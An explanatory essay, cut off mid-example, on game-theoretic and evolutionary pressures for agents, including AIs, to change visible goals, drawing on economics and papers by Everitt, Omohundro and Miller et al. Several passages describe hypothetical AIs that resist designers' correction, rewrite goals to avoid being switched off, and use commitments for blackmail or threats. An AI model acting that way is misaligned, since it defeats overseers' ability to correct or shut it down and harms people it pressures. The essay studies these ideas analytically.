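# When other agents reward an AI for changing its goals

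## The question and the ideas behind it

People, firms and AI systems often treat one another according to what they think the other wants. An agent may therefore achieve its present goals better by giving some of them up. Suppose an AI agent buys parts for a manufacturer and wants only to cut the manufacturer's costs. A supplier has an unreleased design that would save the manufacturer a lot of money, but a buyer that knew the design could also take it to a cheaper rival. The supplier can inspect the buyer's code and instructions, and will share the design only if the buyer comes to care about the supplier's interests too. A buyer that cares only about costs doesn't get the design, so it ends up with higher costs than a buyer that also cares about the supplier.

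This kind of pressure can change goals in three ways. The first is self-modification, in which an agent deliberately changes its own goals, code or instructions. Here, the buyer changes its goals because it has worked out that doing so is to its advantage. The second is training, which can change the buyer's goals without any decision by the buyer. If developers reward the system for closing deals, and suppliers close deals only with buyers that treat them well, then the suppliers in effect hand out the reward, and training strengthens whatever dispositions earned it. The third is selection among competing systems, in which no single system changes. Buyers that care about suppliers win more business, so their makers deploy more copies of them, and the other buyers drop out of use.

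Selection can also act on goals for reasons that have little to do with partners. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that obsession with a single goal, such as making paperclips, confines a system to a very small niche, while a plurality of values keeps intelligence adaptable in an unpredictable world. This theoretical claim is about how widely useful a system can be, and it would apply even if nobody could see the system's goals. Evidence for one route is therefore not necessarily evidence for another. An agent that would never rewrite itself may still lose its goals in training, or customers may leave it because its goals stay the same.

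### Payoffs, promises and commitments

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, not as a means to something else. If the buyer starts treating suppliers well only because a good reputation brings discounts, it has changed its conduct but not its final goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that more or less any final goal can be combined with more or less any level of intelligence. If that is right, intelligence alone will not make the buyer care about the supplier, and any pressure to care has to come from another source.

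Material payoff is the resources or reproductive success that an agent gets from an interaction, regardless of what it wants. Subjective utility is the scale by which the agent ranks outcomes when it chooses. The two coincide for an agent that wants only its own material gain, but can differ for any other agent.

The Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect, shows why the difference matters. Here the supplier cooperates by sharing the design, and the buyer cooperates by keeping it confidential. The material payoffs are below, with the buyer's first in each cell.

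| | Supplier cooperates | Supplier defects |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Buyer defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the supplier cooperates, the buyer gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the supplier defects, the buyer gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. The buyer therefore does better by defecting either way, and so does the supplier. If each wants only their own material payoff, both defect and get 1, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

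A promise made beforehand does not help, because it changes none of the four payoffs, and a buyer that planned to defect would make the same promise as one that planned to keep it. An enforceable contract helps by changing the payoffs. If a court takes 3 from anyone who defects, defecting on a cooperator brings 2 while cooperating brings 3, and defecting on a defector brings −2 while cooperating brings 0. Any fine above 2 makes cooperating the better choice whatever the other side does.

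The contract is a commitment, which is a restriction on one's own later choices that others can see and rely on. It removes an option that looks valuable, but the player gains because the other side now behaves differently. The economist Thomas Schelling drew attention to this advantage in 1960. In *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, a survey of the economics literature, Alger and Weibull (2018) write that later findings about evolving preferences in a sense confirm Schelling's observation.

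Courts can hold an agent to a commitment, and the agent's own goals may do so too. *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank, 1987) gives the example of blushing. A blush may expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but being known as a blusher can be a great advantage where trust matters. In Frank's model, people's tastes emerge according to how well they solve a class of market failures, all of which require people to bind themselves to actions that will later seem unattractive. On this view, a conscience can bind people in some of the ways a contract does. The resulting tastes look very different from the self-interest of conventional models.

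Suppose the supplier decides first and the buyer responds. A buyer that wants only its own payoff will answer cooperation with defection, because it then gets 5 instead of 3. The supplier foresees this and withholds the design, so both get 1. Now suppose the buyer has a conscience that makes it prefer to return cooperation for cooperation, and the supplier can see this. The supplier can expect 3 from sharing and 1 from withholding, so it shares, and the buyer gets 3 as well. By changing its goals, the buyer gives up the chance to get 5, but a supplier that knew its original goals would not have given it that chance.

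Concern for the supplier would not have been enough to make the supplier cooperate. Suppose the buyer's subjective utility is its own material payoff plus 0.8 times the supplier's. It then values mutual cooperation at 5.4, exploiting the supplier at 5, being exploited at 4 and mutual defection at 1.8. This buyer cooperates whatever the supplier does, so a supplier that knows this and wants only its own payoff will defect and get 5. The buyer in the opening example therefore has to be a conditional cooperator, an agent that prefers to cooperate if it expects the other side to cooperate.

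### Preferences that evolve

Frank asked which tastes would serve a person who could choose them. Economists have since studied much the same question using models in which nobody chooses their tastes. Alger and Weibull trace the standard method to a 1992 paper by Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari, who proposed treating preferences as the outcome of an evolutionary process. Economists now call this method the indirect evolutionary approach.

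Such a model has two layers. In the first, individuals meet and play a game, each acting on its own subjective utility. Their choices settle into a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player would prefer to switch given what the others do. In the second, the modeller adds up the material payoffs from those equilibria, and the preferences whose holders earned more spread through the population. The usual interpretation is that behaviour adapts quickly and preferences slowly, so play settles before the mix of preferences changes.

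The approach is indirect because individuals choose their actions and evolution acts on the preferences behind those choices. In older evolutionary game theory, each individual carries a fixed strategy. Alger (2022), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, objects that this conflicts with the idea that people understand their situation and choose how to act.

The buyer with the 0.8 weight shows how the layers work. If a few such altruists enter a large population of agents that want only their own payoff, and pairs form at random, nearly every altruist meets a self-interested partner, cooperates, and gets 0 while the partner gets 5. The altruist still prefers this outcome to mutual defection, since it values the first at 4 and the second at only 1.8. But only material payoff counts in the second layer, and the altruists die out because they earn the least.

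A preference is evolutionarily stable if a small group of newcomers with another preference cannot displace it. Residents earn an average material payoff R, and newcomers, who make up a share ε of the population, earn an average of M. The residents' preference is stable against the newcomers' if R > M for every ε between zero and some positive threshold. Alger and Weibull require this to hold in every equilibrium that the mixed population might reach. They require much less to call a preference unstable. One rival preference need only earn more in one equilibrium, however rare the rival becomes. Some preferences are neither stable nor unstable.

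The test is easiest to run on fixed strategies. In a population of unconditional cooperators, residents average 3(1 − ε) and newcomers who defect average 5(1 − ε) + ε. The newcomers do better at every ε, so cooperation is not stable. In a population of defectors, residents average (1 − ε) + 5ε and newcomers who cooperate average 3ε. The residents do better, so defection is stable. The calculation is harder for preferences than for fixed strategies, because what each individual does may depend on what it knows about its partner. In Güth and Yaari's example, the players knew each other's preferences, and reciprocity was evolutionarily stable.

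These models describe populations, not individual agents' decisions. Alger and Weibull point out that most analyses are static and allow only two preferences at a time. Preferences can be passed on culturally as well as biologically, and one can read the spread of a preference as the spread of a widely copied AI system. This reading covers selection, and perhaps training, but leaves open whether an agent would ever choose to change its own goals.

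### Why a rational agent might keep its goals

The standard argument is that it would not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* defines someone as instrumentally rational insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends. Suppose the cost-cutting buyer considers becoming an agent that wants to collect stamps. It must judge the change by its current goals, so it declines, because nobody would be left in the buyer's job to cut costs. The same reasoning applies to other goals, so writers on AI risk expect very different agents to protect theirs. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) includes the preservation of final goals among the commonly suggested "convergent" goals, which are useful for a very wide range of further goals.

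The argument also applies beyond deliberate goal changes. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) uses similar reasoning to predict that many AI systems able to improve themselves would choose not to, because a more capable successor might not share their goals and could treat them as rivals.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into a theorem. In their model an agent acts in steps. Each action has two parts: something done to the world, and a choice of the policy or utility function that the agent will have at the next step. The environment then returns an observation. The agent values an action by

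Q(h, a) = E[ u(h, a, e) + γ · V(h, a, e; π′) ]

where h is the history so far, a the action, e the observation that comes back, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1. The term π′ is the policy the agent will follow after the modification. V is the value of everything later. Two features of the formula carry the argument. The agent predicts the future correctly, as the work of its modified self, but it scores that future by u, the utility function it has today.

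Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent which starts out choosing optimally by this formula will modify itself only in ways that keep it acting optimally by its original utility function. Their example is a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug that lets it reset its utility function to return the maximum score for any position. The agent leaves the bug alone because, if it used it, its future self would stop trying to win. Bill Hibbard had reached a similar conclusion in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), but for an agent that modifies itself only when it strictly gains by doing so. Everitt and colleagues' theorem also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

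The result depends on how the agent evaluates possible futures. Everitt and colleagues also describe a "hedonistic" agent, which scores each future by whatever utility function it will have at the time. This agent exploits the bug at once. Their "ignorant" agent fails to foresee that a modification will change its later actions, so it is indifferent to modifying itself and may do so by accident, with bad results. A goal-preserving agent will resist its own designers if they got its utility function wrong and want to correct it, which makes it hard to train further.

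In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow approaches the question through decision theory and supposes that an agent's intrinsic desires are randomly selected. Under that assumption, instrumental rationality biases the agent towards keeping those desires. This is a weaker claim than saying that agents always keep their desires, and probably a safer one to make about agents in general.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality supports even this much. They argue that an agent that drops its goal never fails to take a required means to a goal it has. Before the change, it has the goal and has not yet failed to pursue it. After the change, it no longer pursues the goal, but it no longer has the goal either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* describes a related view, on which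 a person who intends an end but not the necessary means can correct this equally well by dropping the end or by intending the means.

The main reply is that the buyer makes its mistake when it decides to become a stamp collector, because at that moment it still wants low costs and can see that its decision will raise them. Keeping the goal is one of the means to achieving it, and the buyer has given up that means. A defender of the timing objection can answer that losing a goal is unlike losing a tool, because no agent remains whose goal goes unmet.

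The reply seems right for any agent that scores the future by its present goals. The change makes the future worse by those goals, and that counts against it even if no one minds later. But the objection still raises a doubt about whether rationality alone requires an agent to score the future this way. The theorem does not settle this, since it assumes the scoring rule. In any case, the timing objection at most removes an obstacle to changing one's goals, without giving a reason to change them.

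A partner's response can give an agent a reason to change its goals. The theorem of Everitt and colleagues assumes that what the environment returns to the agent does not depend on the agent's self-modifications. They call this mainly a technical assumption, and it is harmless for a lone chess player. The assumption fails for the buyer in the opening example, because the supplier reads the buyer's goals before deciding whether to share the design. The argument for goal preservation does not apply to this buyer, since it covers only agents whose goals do not affect how others treat them.

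The buyer can still use the formula without the assumption. Let u be the buyer's own material payoff. The buyer gets 1 if it keeps its goals, because the supplier withholds the design, and 3 if it becomes a conditional cooperator. The change is therefore worth 2 per deal by the buyer's current goals, minus any payoff it loses elsewhere because of its new concern for suppliers. Omohundro, whose 2008 paper is a standard source for the goal-preservation argument, allowed an exception for game-theoretic cases like this. The buyer gains only if the supplier can see the change, so a buyer whose preferences stay hidden has no such reason to make it.

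## The case that visible goals come under pressure to change

The buyer gained by caring about suppliers because a supplier could see that it cared. Economists have found that, in a wide range of games, an agent whose preferences others can see often earns more by wanting something other than its own material payoff. The preferences that help it are sometimes much less pleasant than concern for suppliers.

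### A taste for refusing unfair offers

Güth and Yaari's 1992 paper was about bargaining. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, each takes its share, and if it refuses, both get nothing. A responder that wants only money should accept any offer above zero. But in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations*, Huck and Oechssler (1998) point out that in experiments many people offer fair shares and responders systematically refuse unfair ones. A taste for refusing unfair offers looks like a handicap, since every refusal costs the responder money.

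Güth and Yaari showed how the taste could spread anyway. In their model, as Noeske (2011) recounts in *A Dynamic Model of Reciprocity with Asymmetric Equilibrium Payoffs*, players can observe each other's types, so individuals who tend to reject unfair offers end up with more money than opportunists who accept anything.

A made-up example shows why. The sum is 10, and the proposer can offer either 5 or 2. Everyone is the proposer half the time and makes whichever offer earns them more. Proposers offer 2 to an opportunist and 5 to a refuser, who would turn down 2. When proposing, both types earn the same on average because they face the same mix of responders. When responding, refusers get 5 and opportunists get 2, so refusers earn an average of 1.5 more per game, whatever their share of the population. A few refusers can therefore take over a population of opportunists, but not the reverse.

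As long as proposers can recognise the refusers' taste, the refusers never have to refuse anything and lose nothing by having it. *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives* (Güth, 1995) extended the argument to retaliation. Individuals with an incentive to answer harm with harm had more reproductive success, even though retaliating could no longer prevent the damage.

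This is a narrow kind of reciprocity. Noeske notes that Güth and Yaari's agents get no satisfaction from making fair offers, so they treat others fairly only when they expect an unfair offer to be refused. If proposers could offer any amount, a responder that visibly insisted on 8 would do better than one that insisted on 5. Responders in this game gain from making a visible demand, whether or not it is a demand for fairness.

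### Two firms that choose what to want

The same advantage appears in ordinary competition between firms, where it is easy to calculate. Two firms sell the same product. Each chooses how much to produce, the price is 12 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. If firm 1 produces q₁ and firm 2 produces q₂, firm 1's profit is

π₁ = (12 − q₁ − q₂) · q₁

An ordinary profit-seeking firm raises its output until producing more would not increase its profit. For firm 1 this happens when 12 − 2q₁ − q₂ = 0, so its best output is 6 − q₂/2. By the same reasoning, firm 2's best output is 6 − q₁/2. Both conditions hold only when each firm produces 4. The price is then 4, and each firm earns 16.

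Now suppose that firm 1 also values output for its own sake, at 3 per unit, and that firm 2 can see this. Firm 1's subjective utility is π₁ + 3q₁. Its condition becomes 15 − 2q₁ − q₂ = 0, and its best output rises to 7.5 − q₂/2. Firm 2 still follows its old rule, q₂ = 6 − q₁/2, and substituting this gives q₁ = 4.5 + q₁/4. Firm 1 therefore produces 6, and firm 2 cuts its output to 3. The price is 3, firm 1 earns 18, and firm 2 earns 9.

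Firm 1 makes more profit because firm 2 can see that it no longer cares only about profit. With firm 2 producing 3, firm 1 could earn 20.25 by cutting its own output to 4.5, but firm 2 stays at 3 only because it knows that firm 1 won't do this. The firms would also choose outputs of 6 and 3 if firm 1 could fix its output first and firm 2 had to respond, so firm 1's visible taste for output has the same effect as committing to produce 6. If firm 2 couldn't see the taste and went on producing 4, firm 1 would produce 5.5 and earn only 13.75.

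Firm 2 can play the same trick. Let t₁ and t₂ be the bonuses that the firms place on each unit of their own output. Solving the two conditions as before gives firm 1 an output of (12 + 2t₁ − t₂)/3, at a price of (12 − t₁ − t₂)/3. Its profit is therefore

π₁ = (12 − t₁ − t₂)(12 + 2t₁ − t₂) / 9

which is highest when t₁ = 3 − t₂/4. Against a firm with no bonus, the best bonus is 3, as in the example. If both firms choose their bonuses in this way, then t = 3 − t/4 for each, and both settle on 2.4. Each produces 4.8, the price falls to 2.4, and each earns 11.52.

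The profits below compare having no bonus with having a bonus of 2.4. Firm 1's profit comes first in each cell.

| | Firm 2 wants only profit | Firm 2 has the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 wants only profit | 16, 16 | 10.24, 17.92 |
| Firm 1 has the bonus | 17.92, 10.24 | 11.52, 11.52 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players choose goals instead of actions. Each firm earns more with the bonus, whatever the other firm's goal, but when both have it, each earns 4.48 less than if both simply sought profit. A firm that dropped the bonus alone would earn even less, 10.24. Even by their new goal, profit plus 2.4 per unit, both firms would do better if both produced 4 again, since each would score 25.6 instead of 23.04. Customers gain from the change because they pay 2.4 instead of 4.

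A firm's owner can produce this effect without changing their own goals. In the 1980s John Vickers, Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd, and Steven Sklivas studied owners who delegate decisions to managers and choose what to reward them for. An owner who wants only profit may do best with a manager who also cares about output or sales, as long as rivals know about the arrangement. Economists call this strategic delegation. Similarly, the manufacturer in the opening example may pay less if its buying agent cares about something besides costs.

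### Why a small distortion nearly always pays

*What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) proves that the two-firm result doesn't depend on a convenient choice of game and bonus. The paper challenges a well-known argument by the economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman that competition drives out firms that fail to maximise profit, so economists can safely assume that the survivors do maximise it.

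Heifetz and colleagues write each player's subjective utility as its material payoff plus a distortion:

U(x, y, τ) = Π(x, y) + B(x, y, τ)

Here x is the player's own action, y is the other player's action, and Π is material payoff. The number τ measures how strong the distortion B is, and B disappears when τ = 0. In one family of distortions, negative values of τ might represent spite and positive values altruism. The bonus on output is another family, with B = τx.

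Their theorem shows that in almost every game, and for almost every family of distortions, a player facing an undistorted opponent earns more material payoff with some nonzero degree of distortion than with none. It also shows that, as a result, the population never converges on pure payoff maximisation under any standard process in which higher earners spread at the expense of lower earners. The mathematics also applies when the number of each type stays the same but successful types take part in a larger share of the interactions. For example, buyers that care about suppliers might win more business.

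The theorem needs several assumptions:

- Actions vary continuously, as output does, and payoffs change smoothly with them.
- Players settle on an equilibrium in which nobody randomises and nobody's action is at the limit of its range.
- Each player can see the other's preferences.

"Almost every" here means that the exceptions have measure zero, which roughly means that a game drawn at random would have zero probability of being one. Exceptions do exist, such as two firms whose outputs don't affect each other.

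The proof compares two effects of a small distortion. Let f(τ) be the material payoff that a player gets in equilibrium when its distortion has degree τ and its opponent has none. The chain rule gives

df/dτ = (∂Π/∂x)(dx/dτ) + (∂Π/∂y)(dy/dτ)

The first term is the direct effect, which comes from the change in the player's own action. At τ = 0 the player is already choosing the action that maximises its material payoff, so ∂Π/∂x and the direct effect are both zero. A small change in the player's action therefore barely changes its payoff if the opponent's action stays fixed. The second term is the indirect effect, which comes from the opponent's response. The opponent has been maximising its own payoff, not the player's, so this term is zero only by coincidence. Most of the proof is devoted to showing that such coincidences are rare. When the indirect effect is not zero, a small τ with the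 same sign raises the player's material payoff.

A small bonus gains firm 1 much more than it costs. If firm 1 gets a bonus t and firm 2 gets none, firm 1 raises its output by 2t/3, which would cost it 4t²/9 in profit if firm 2 did nothing. But firm 2 cuts its output by t/3, which raises the price of everything firm 1 sells by t/3 and so adds 4t/3 + 2t²/9 to firm 1's profit. With a bonus of 0.1, firm 1 loses about 0.004 from its extra output and gains about 0.136 from firm 2's cut. With a bonus of 3, it loses 4 and gains 6. Because the cost grows with the square of the bonus, a moderate bonus raises firm 1's profit but a very large one lowers it.

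The theorem guarantees that some pressure exists, but it puts no lower limit on its strength. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, work out where the pressure leads in a more general version of the two-firm game, with profit (α − by − x)x. The number b measures how strongly the other firm's output lowers one's own price, compared with the effect of one's own output. They show that under any such selection process the whole population converges on a bonus of

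b²α / (4 + 2b − b²)

With α = 12, this approaches 2.4 as b approaches 1, the case of identical products. With b = 0.1, it is about 0.03, so agents that barely affect one another are under hardly any pressure to change.

In that paper, the distortion is a mistake about the facts. The firms overestimate demand, and an overestimate of 2.4 makes a firm behave exactly as if it valued output at 2.4 per unit. Moderate optimists take over, while realists and wild optimists die out. A rival responds to what a firm is going to do, whether the cause is an odd goal or an odd belief. This kind of selection could therefore distort an agent's beliefs instead of its goals.

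### When altruism pays and when spite does

The theorem doesn't predict which way preferences will move. For concern about others, the direction depends on how the other side responds when a player puts in more effort. If it also puts in more, economists call the actions strategic complements; if it puts in less, they call them strategic substitutes. Noeske states, in line with earlier work by Helmut Bester, Werner Güth and Alex Possajennikov, that players come to show positive concern for each other when actions are complements and negative concern when they are substitutes.

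An altruist benefits when the other side responds to a change in effort by changing its own effort in the same direction. If effort helps others, the altruist makes more of it and the other side follows. If effort harms others, as it might in an advertising war, the altruist makes less of it and the other side also holds back. A spiteful player does better than an altruist when the other side responds in the opposite direction. An altruist that contributes more to a shared project finds its partner contributing less, and an altruistic firm that cuts its output to spare a rival finds the rival expanding. A spiteful player does the reverse, which leads the partner to contribute more or the rival to cut its output.

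The profit function (α − by − x)x covers both possibilities. Let each player's subjective utility be its own payoff plus a weight w times the other's. Heifetz and colleagues show that the population converges on

w = −b / (2 + b)

when b lies between −1/2 and 2/5 and isn't zero. A negative b means that each player's effort raises the other's payoff and encourages more effort in return. Take α = 12 and b = −0.4. The weight is then 0.25, so a player values 4 for its partner as much as 1 for itself. Two selfish players would each choose 7.5 units of effort and earn 56.25. Two players with the weight of 0.25 choose 8 and earn 57.6, so here the pressure to change leaves everyone better off.

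For the two firms with identical products, b is 1 and the same formula gives a weight of −1/3. A firm with this weight would give up 1 of its own profit to make its rival lose more than 3. If both firms have this weight, each produces 4.5 and earns 13.5, less than the 16 each would earn if both were selfish.

A lone altruist's partner usually gains too, and may gain more than the altruist does. In the example with b = −0.4, if only one player has the weight of 0.25, it earns about 56.34, which is 0.09 more than a selfish player would earn in its place. Its selfish partner earns about 57.44, a gain of 1.19. The weight still spreads in a large population, because altruists earn more against the typical partner than selfish players do. A player that cared about coming out ahead of its partner would have no reason to adopt the weight.

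The result also depends on which preferences the modeller allows. Bester and Güth considered only weights from 0 to 1, and found that pure selfishness was stable when actions were substitutes. Friedel Bolle then allowed negative weights in the same game, and found that spite was stable instead.

### Altruism in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The theorem does not cover games with a few separate actions, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. A small distortion may change nobody's choice there, so the comparison of small costs and gains has nothing to work on. Larger distortions can still matter. Salahshour and Couzin (2025), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, simulate a population of 10,000 agents that starts out entirely selfish. Each agent has an altruistic trait δ between 0 and 1, and values an outcome at

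(1 − δ) × own payoff + δ × the other's payoff

The rest of the model follows the indirect evolutionary approach, and offspring inherit δ with occasional random mutations.

In Salahshour and Couzin's Prisoner's Dilemma, as in the one between the buyer and the supplier, exploiting a cooperator brings 5, mutual defection 1 and being exploited 0. They vary the payoff from mutual cooperation, C. An agent facing a cooperator values cooperation at C and defection at 5(1 − δ), so it cooperates if δ is above (5 − C)/5. An agent facing a defector values cooperation at 5δ and defection at 1, so it cooperates if δ is above 1/5.

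With C = 3, as in the buyer's game, an agent needs a δ above 0.4 to return cooperation, but an agent with a δ above 0.2 cooperates even with defectors. Every agent altruistic enough to be a good partner is therefore easy to exploit, and defectors win. With C = 4.5, the threshold for returning cooperation falls to 0.1. Agents with a δ between 0.1 and 0.2 now return cooperation but don't cooperate with defectors, and selfish agents lose the benefits of cooperation because others can see that they are selfish.

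Cooperation evolves in the model only when C is above 4. This fits the rule about complements. Above 4, an agent gives up less by cooperating when its partner cooperates than when its partner defects, so one side's cooperation encourages the other's. Below 4, the reverse is true.

Even then the population doesn't stabilize. Defectors no longer dominate it permanently, but they keep returning. While they are rare, unconditional cooperators do best, because conditional cooperators sometimes withhold cooperation from one another. As unconditional cooperators multiply, defectors find more agents to exploit and spread. Conditional cooperators then do best, since they defect against defectors but still cooperate with the remaining unconditional cooperators. Defectors become rare again, and the cycle repeats.

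Salahshour and Couzin describe their mechanism as a way to reach robust cooperation in every class of two-player, two-action game. That seems too strong for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperation is possible only if C is above 4. They also assume that each agent knows exactly how altruistic the other is, and they call this assumption crucial. They think it reasonable for small groups, or where reputations and visible cues reveal what people are like.

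The limit at C = 4 comes partly from the goals the model allows. Its agents can put a fixed weight on the other side's payoff, but they cannot simply prefer to return cooperation. Tu and Juang (2018), in *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations*, let newcomers have any preferences. They find that when everyone can see everyone's preferences, an outcome is stable only if it is Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off. Earlier models with a single population gave the same result.

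The reason is what theorists call a secret handshake. In a population of defectors in the buyer's game, everyone earns 1. Suppose newcomers arrive who defect against the residents but cooperate with each other. If they make up a share ε of the population, they earn (1 − ε) + 3ε on average, which is more than 1 however few they are. Unlike unconditional cooperators, they lose nothing when they meet defectors.

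By the same reasoning, the two firms' bonus of 2.4 would not be stable. Newcomers could produce 4.8 against firms with the bonus, earning the same 11.52 as those firms, but only 3 against each other, earning 18 each. The firms ended up worse off partly because the only goal they could choose was a bonus on their own output. A wider choice of goals can let agents avoid this loss, though in this case their customers would pay 6 instead of 2.4. Tu and Juang's result rules out inefficient outcomes but does not guarantee that any efficient one will last. It also depends on newcomers being able to recognise each other's preferences.

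## The case that advanced AIs would rewrite their own goals

In the economists' models, a taste spreads because those who have it earn more. An AI system that understood these models and could edit its own code could work out which taste would earn it more and give itself that taste, without waiting for selection.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro allowed for this in the 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a presentation of the paper, Omohundro (2009) described three exceptions to the rule that AI systems will protect their goals. A system might have a goal that is about its own goals. It might run short of storage and delete parts of its goals that it never expects to need. Or it might face an opponent and add to its goals a desire to punish anyone who harms it, even if doing so also harms the system. If it reveals this desire, the opponent has a reason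 not to attack, so the system, like the responders who refuse unfair offers, may never have to act on it. Omohundro found this last case the most interesting and credited it to Carl Shulman.

In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro added cases in which the system is the weaker party. A very poor system might accept payment for adopting a marketer's goals. A defeated military system might give up some of its goals to escape destruction, and a criminal system might add respect for the law to its goals to avoid prison. Omohundro still called such situations rare and artificial. Bostrom described a more ordinary one, in which an agent misses good deals because partners can't trust it. The agent could make keeping its commitments a final goal and let others check the change.

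Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, turned these remarks into a general argument. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system with roughly human or greater ability across most mental tasks. The paper begins with a story about an AGI that wants only paperclips. It expects its programmers to turn it off and knows they won't believe a promise to look after them, so it rewrites its goals to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' wishes. Later it notices that everyone else still has reason to fear it, and it gives a third of the weight to humanity. It makes each change because it expects more paperclips as a result.

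They give three conditions that probably cover most cases in which an AI would want to change its goals:

- The AI expects the change to leave it better off by its old goals.
- It cares how other agents will treat it.
- Other agents can observe its goals, at least in part.

The first condition does the deciding. The other two matter because the first is unlikely to hold without them.

### Why not keep the goal and act differently?

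The journal *Philosophies* published a revised version later that year as *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, together with the referees' reports. One referee thought the first condition was close to a contradiction. If the behaviour that suits a new goal would produce more paperclips than the AI's present behaviour, why wouldn't the AI adopt that behaviour and go on wanting paperclips?

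An AI can sometimes serve its current goal best by changing it. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, gives an example. A more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems kidnaps a paperclip maximiser and reads its goal from its source code. The kidnapper threatens to smash the captive and destroy every paperclip it can find unless the captive adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the captive obeys, the kidnapper promises to build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of Sweden's highest mountain. The captive rewrites its goal because that will lead to more paperclips. It couldn't get the reward by just acting like a conservationist, because the kidnapper can see its goal.

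The buyer from the opening example is in a slightly different position because its supplier cares only whether the buyer will keep the design confidential. The buyer could keep its old goal and plan to cooperate, but a supplier that can read that goal won't believe the plan. The new goal is useful only as a commitment, so anything else that bound the buyer as firmly would work as well. Another referee objected on these grounds that a different way of making decisions might remove the need to change goals at all, but this objection is weaker when the other agent insists that the AI actually hold the new goal.

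The referee who had raised the puzzle accepted that such examples work but doubted that they show anything general. The referee questioned how reliably one agent could read another's goals, and added that if an AI can rewrite its goals at any time, its current goals may be a poor guide to its later behavior. This second doubt seems to merit adding the condition that partners must be able to see that the change will last.

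### Promises, bargains and blackmail

Miller and colleagues describe several ways an AI could benefit from visibly changing its goals. The simplest is that the change could make its promises and threats believable. An AI's promise to reward people for treating it well isn't believable, for the same reason the buyer's promise isn't. Its threats aren't believable either if carrying them out would leave it worse off. In both cases, the AI would benefit if others could see that it had come to hate breaking its word.

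People often manage without such changes because they have reputations to protect. Reputation may work less well for an AI that can rewrite itself. Suppose, using invented numbers, that breaking a promise gains an AI 10 now but loses it 15 in later business, so it keeps the promise. If it could regain everyone's trust by visibly rewriting its goals, at a loss of 4, breaking the promise would leave it 6 ahead. Partners who knew this would put little faith in its reputation.

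An AI also sends a signal when it declines to change, and it might lose trust if it could have made itself honest and didn't. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary spell that forces a person to tell the truth, which people could cast on themselves before a first date or a criminal trial. Anyone who didn't cast it would look dishonest, although nobody would have thought worse of them before the spell existed.

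An AI could also gain by adopting goals other than honesty. Suppose two agents must agree on how to split $100, and get nothing if they fail. An agent that would find anything below $80 intolerable, and can show this, will probably get $80, but two such agents paired together will get nothing. Now suppose that agents pair up at random, and that two agents without the demand split the money evenly. If a share s of the agents make the demand, they average 80(1 − s) dollars, while the others average 50(1 − s) + 20s. Agents that make the demand earn more than the others only while s is below 0.6. When s reaches 0.6, every agent averages $32, whereas each would have had $50 if nobody had made the demand.

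Goals can also help an AI blackmail others or resist blackmail. A blackmailer has to convince the victim that harm will follow a refusal and won't follow payment. A strong desire to do exactly what it has said would make both believable. A potential victim can protect itself by visibly coming to hate giving in, since there is little point in threatening someone who will never pay. Miller and colleagues admit that such a goal would be hard to write, because it would have to distinguish blackmail from other reasons to pay. The negotiator who insists on $80 looks like a blackmailer, but a barista who won't hand over a latte without $3.95 does not, and the AI may still want to bribe some of its enemies to join it.

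An AI might also want protection against threats that are almost certainly empty. A stranger could claim to control an infinite universe and threaten to rid it of paperclips. Even if a paperclip maximiser put the chance that the threat was real at only one in a trillion, the possible loss would be so large that handing over some resources would look worthwhile. The AI would do better if it visibly stopped caring about threats of this kind.

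An AI might even make use of enemies it can't appease. For example, a paperclip maximiser could change its goals so that it visibly detests green paperclips. Enemies who wanted to hurt it would then make green paperclips, which count as much as any others under its original goal.

The kidnapper's ultimatum was partly blackmail too. If the paperclip maximiser had already made itself immune to threats, the kidnapper would have had to rely on the reward. An AI's eventual goals may therefore depend on whether it changes them before or after a stronger agent makes a demand.

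Allies can change their goals together. A paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser might each adopt a goal that gives half its weight to paperclips and half to thumbtacks. Each can then trust the other, because they want the same thing, and each may expect more of its own product than it could have made alone. A referee of *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* pointed out that this kind of trade roughly conserves the total concern for each goal. The paperclip maximiser gives up half its concern for paperclips, and the thumbtack maximiser takes on about as much. The kidnapper kept its own goal unchanged, so converting its captive left one fewer agent that cared about paperclips.

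### When an honest agent loses its castle

An AI that made itself unable to lie would sometimes be worse off. In Miller and colleagues' example, an AI must defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only the AI finds out which. An attacker will leave the castle alone if it knows the castle is strong, destroy it if it knows the castle is weak, and only raid the fields outside if it is unsure.

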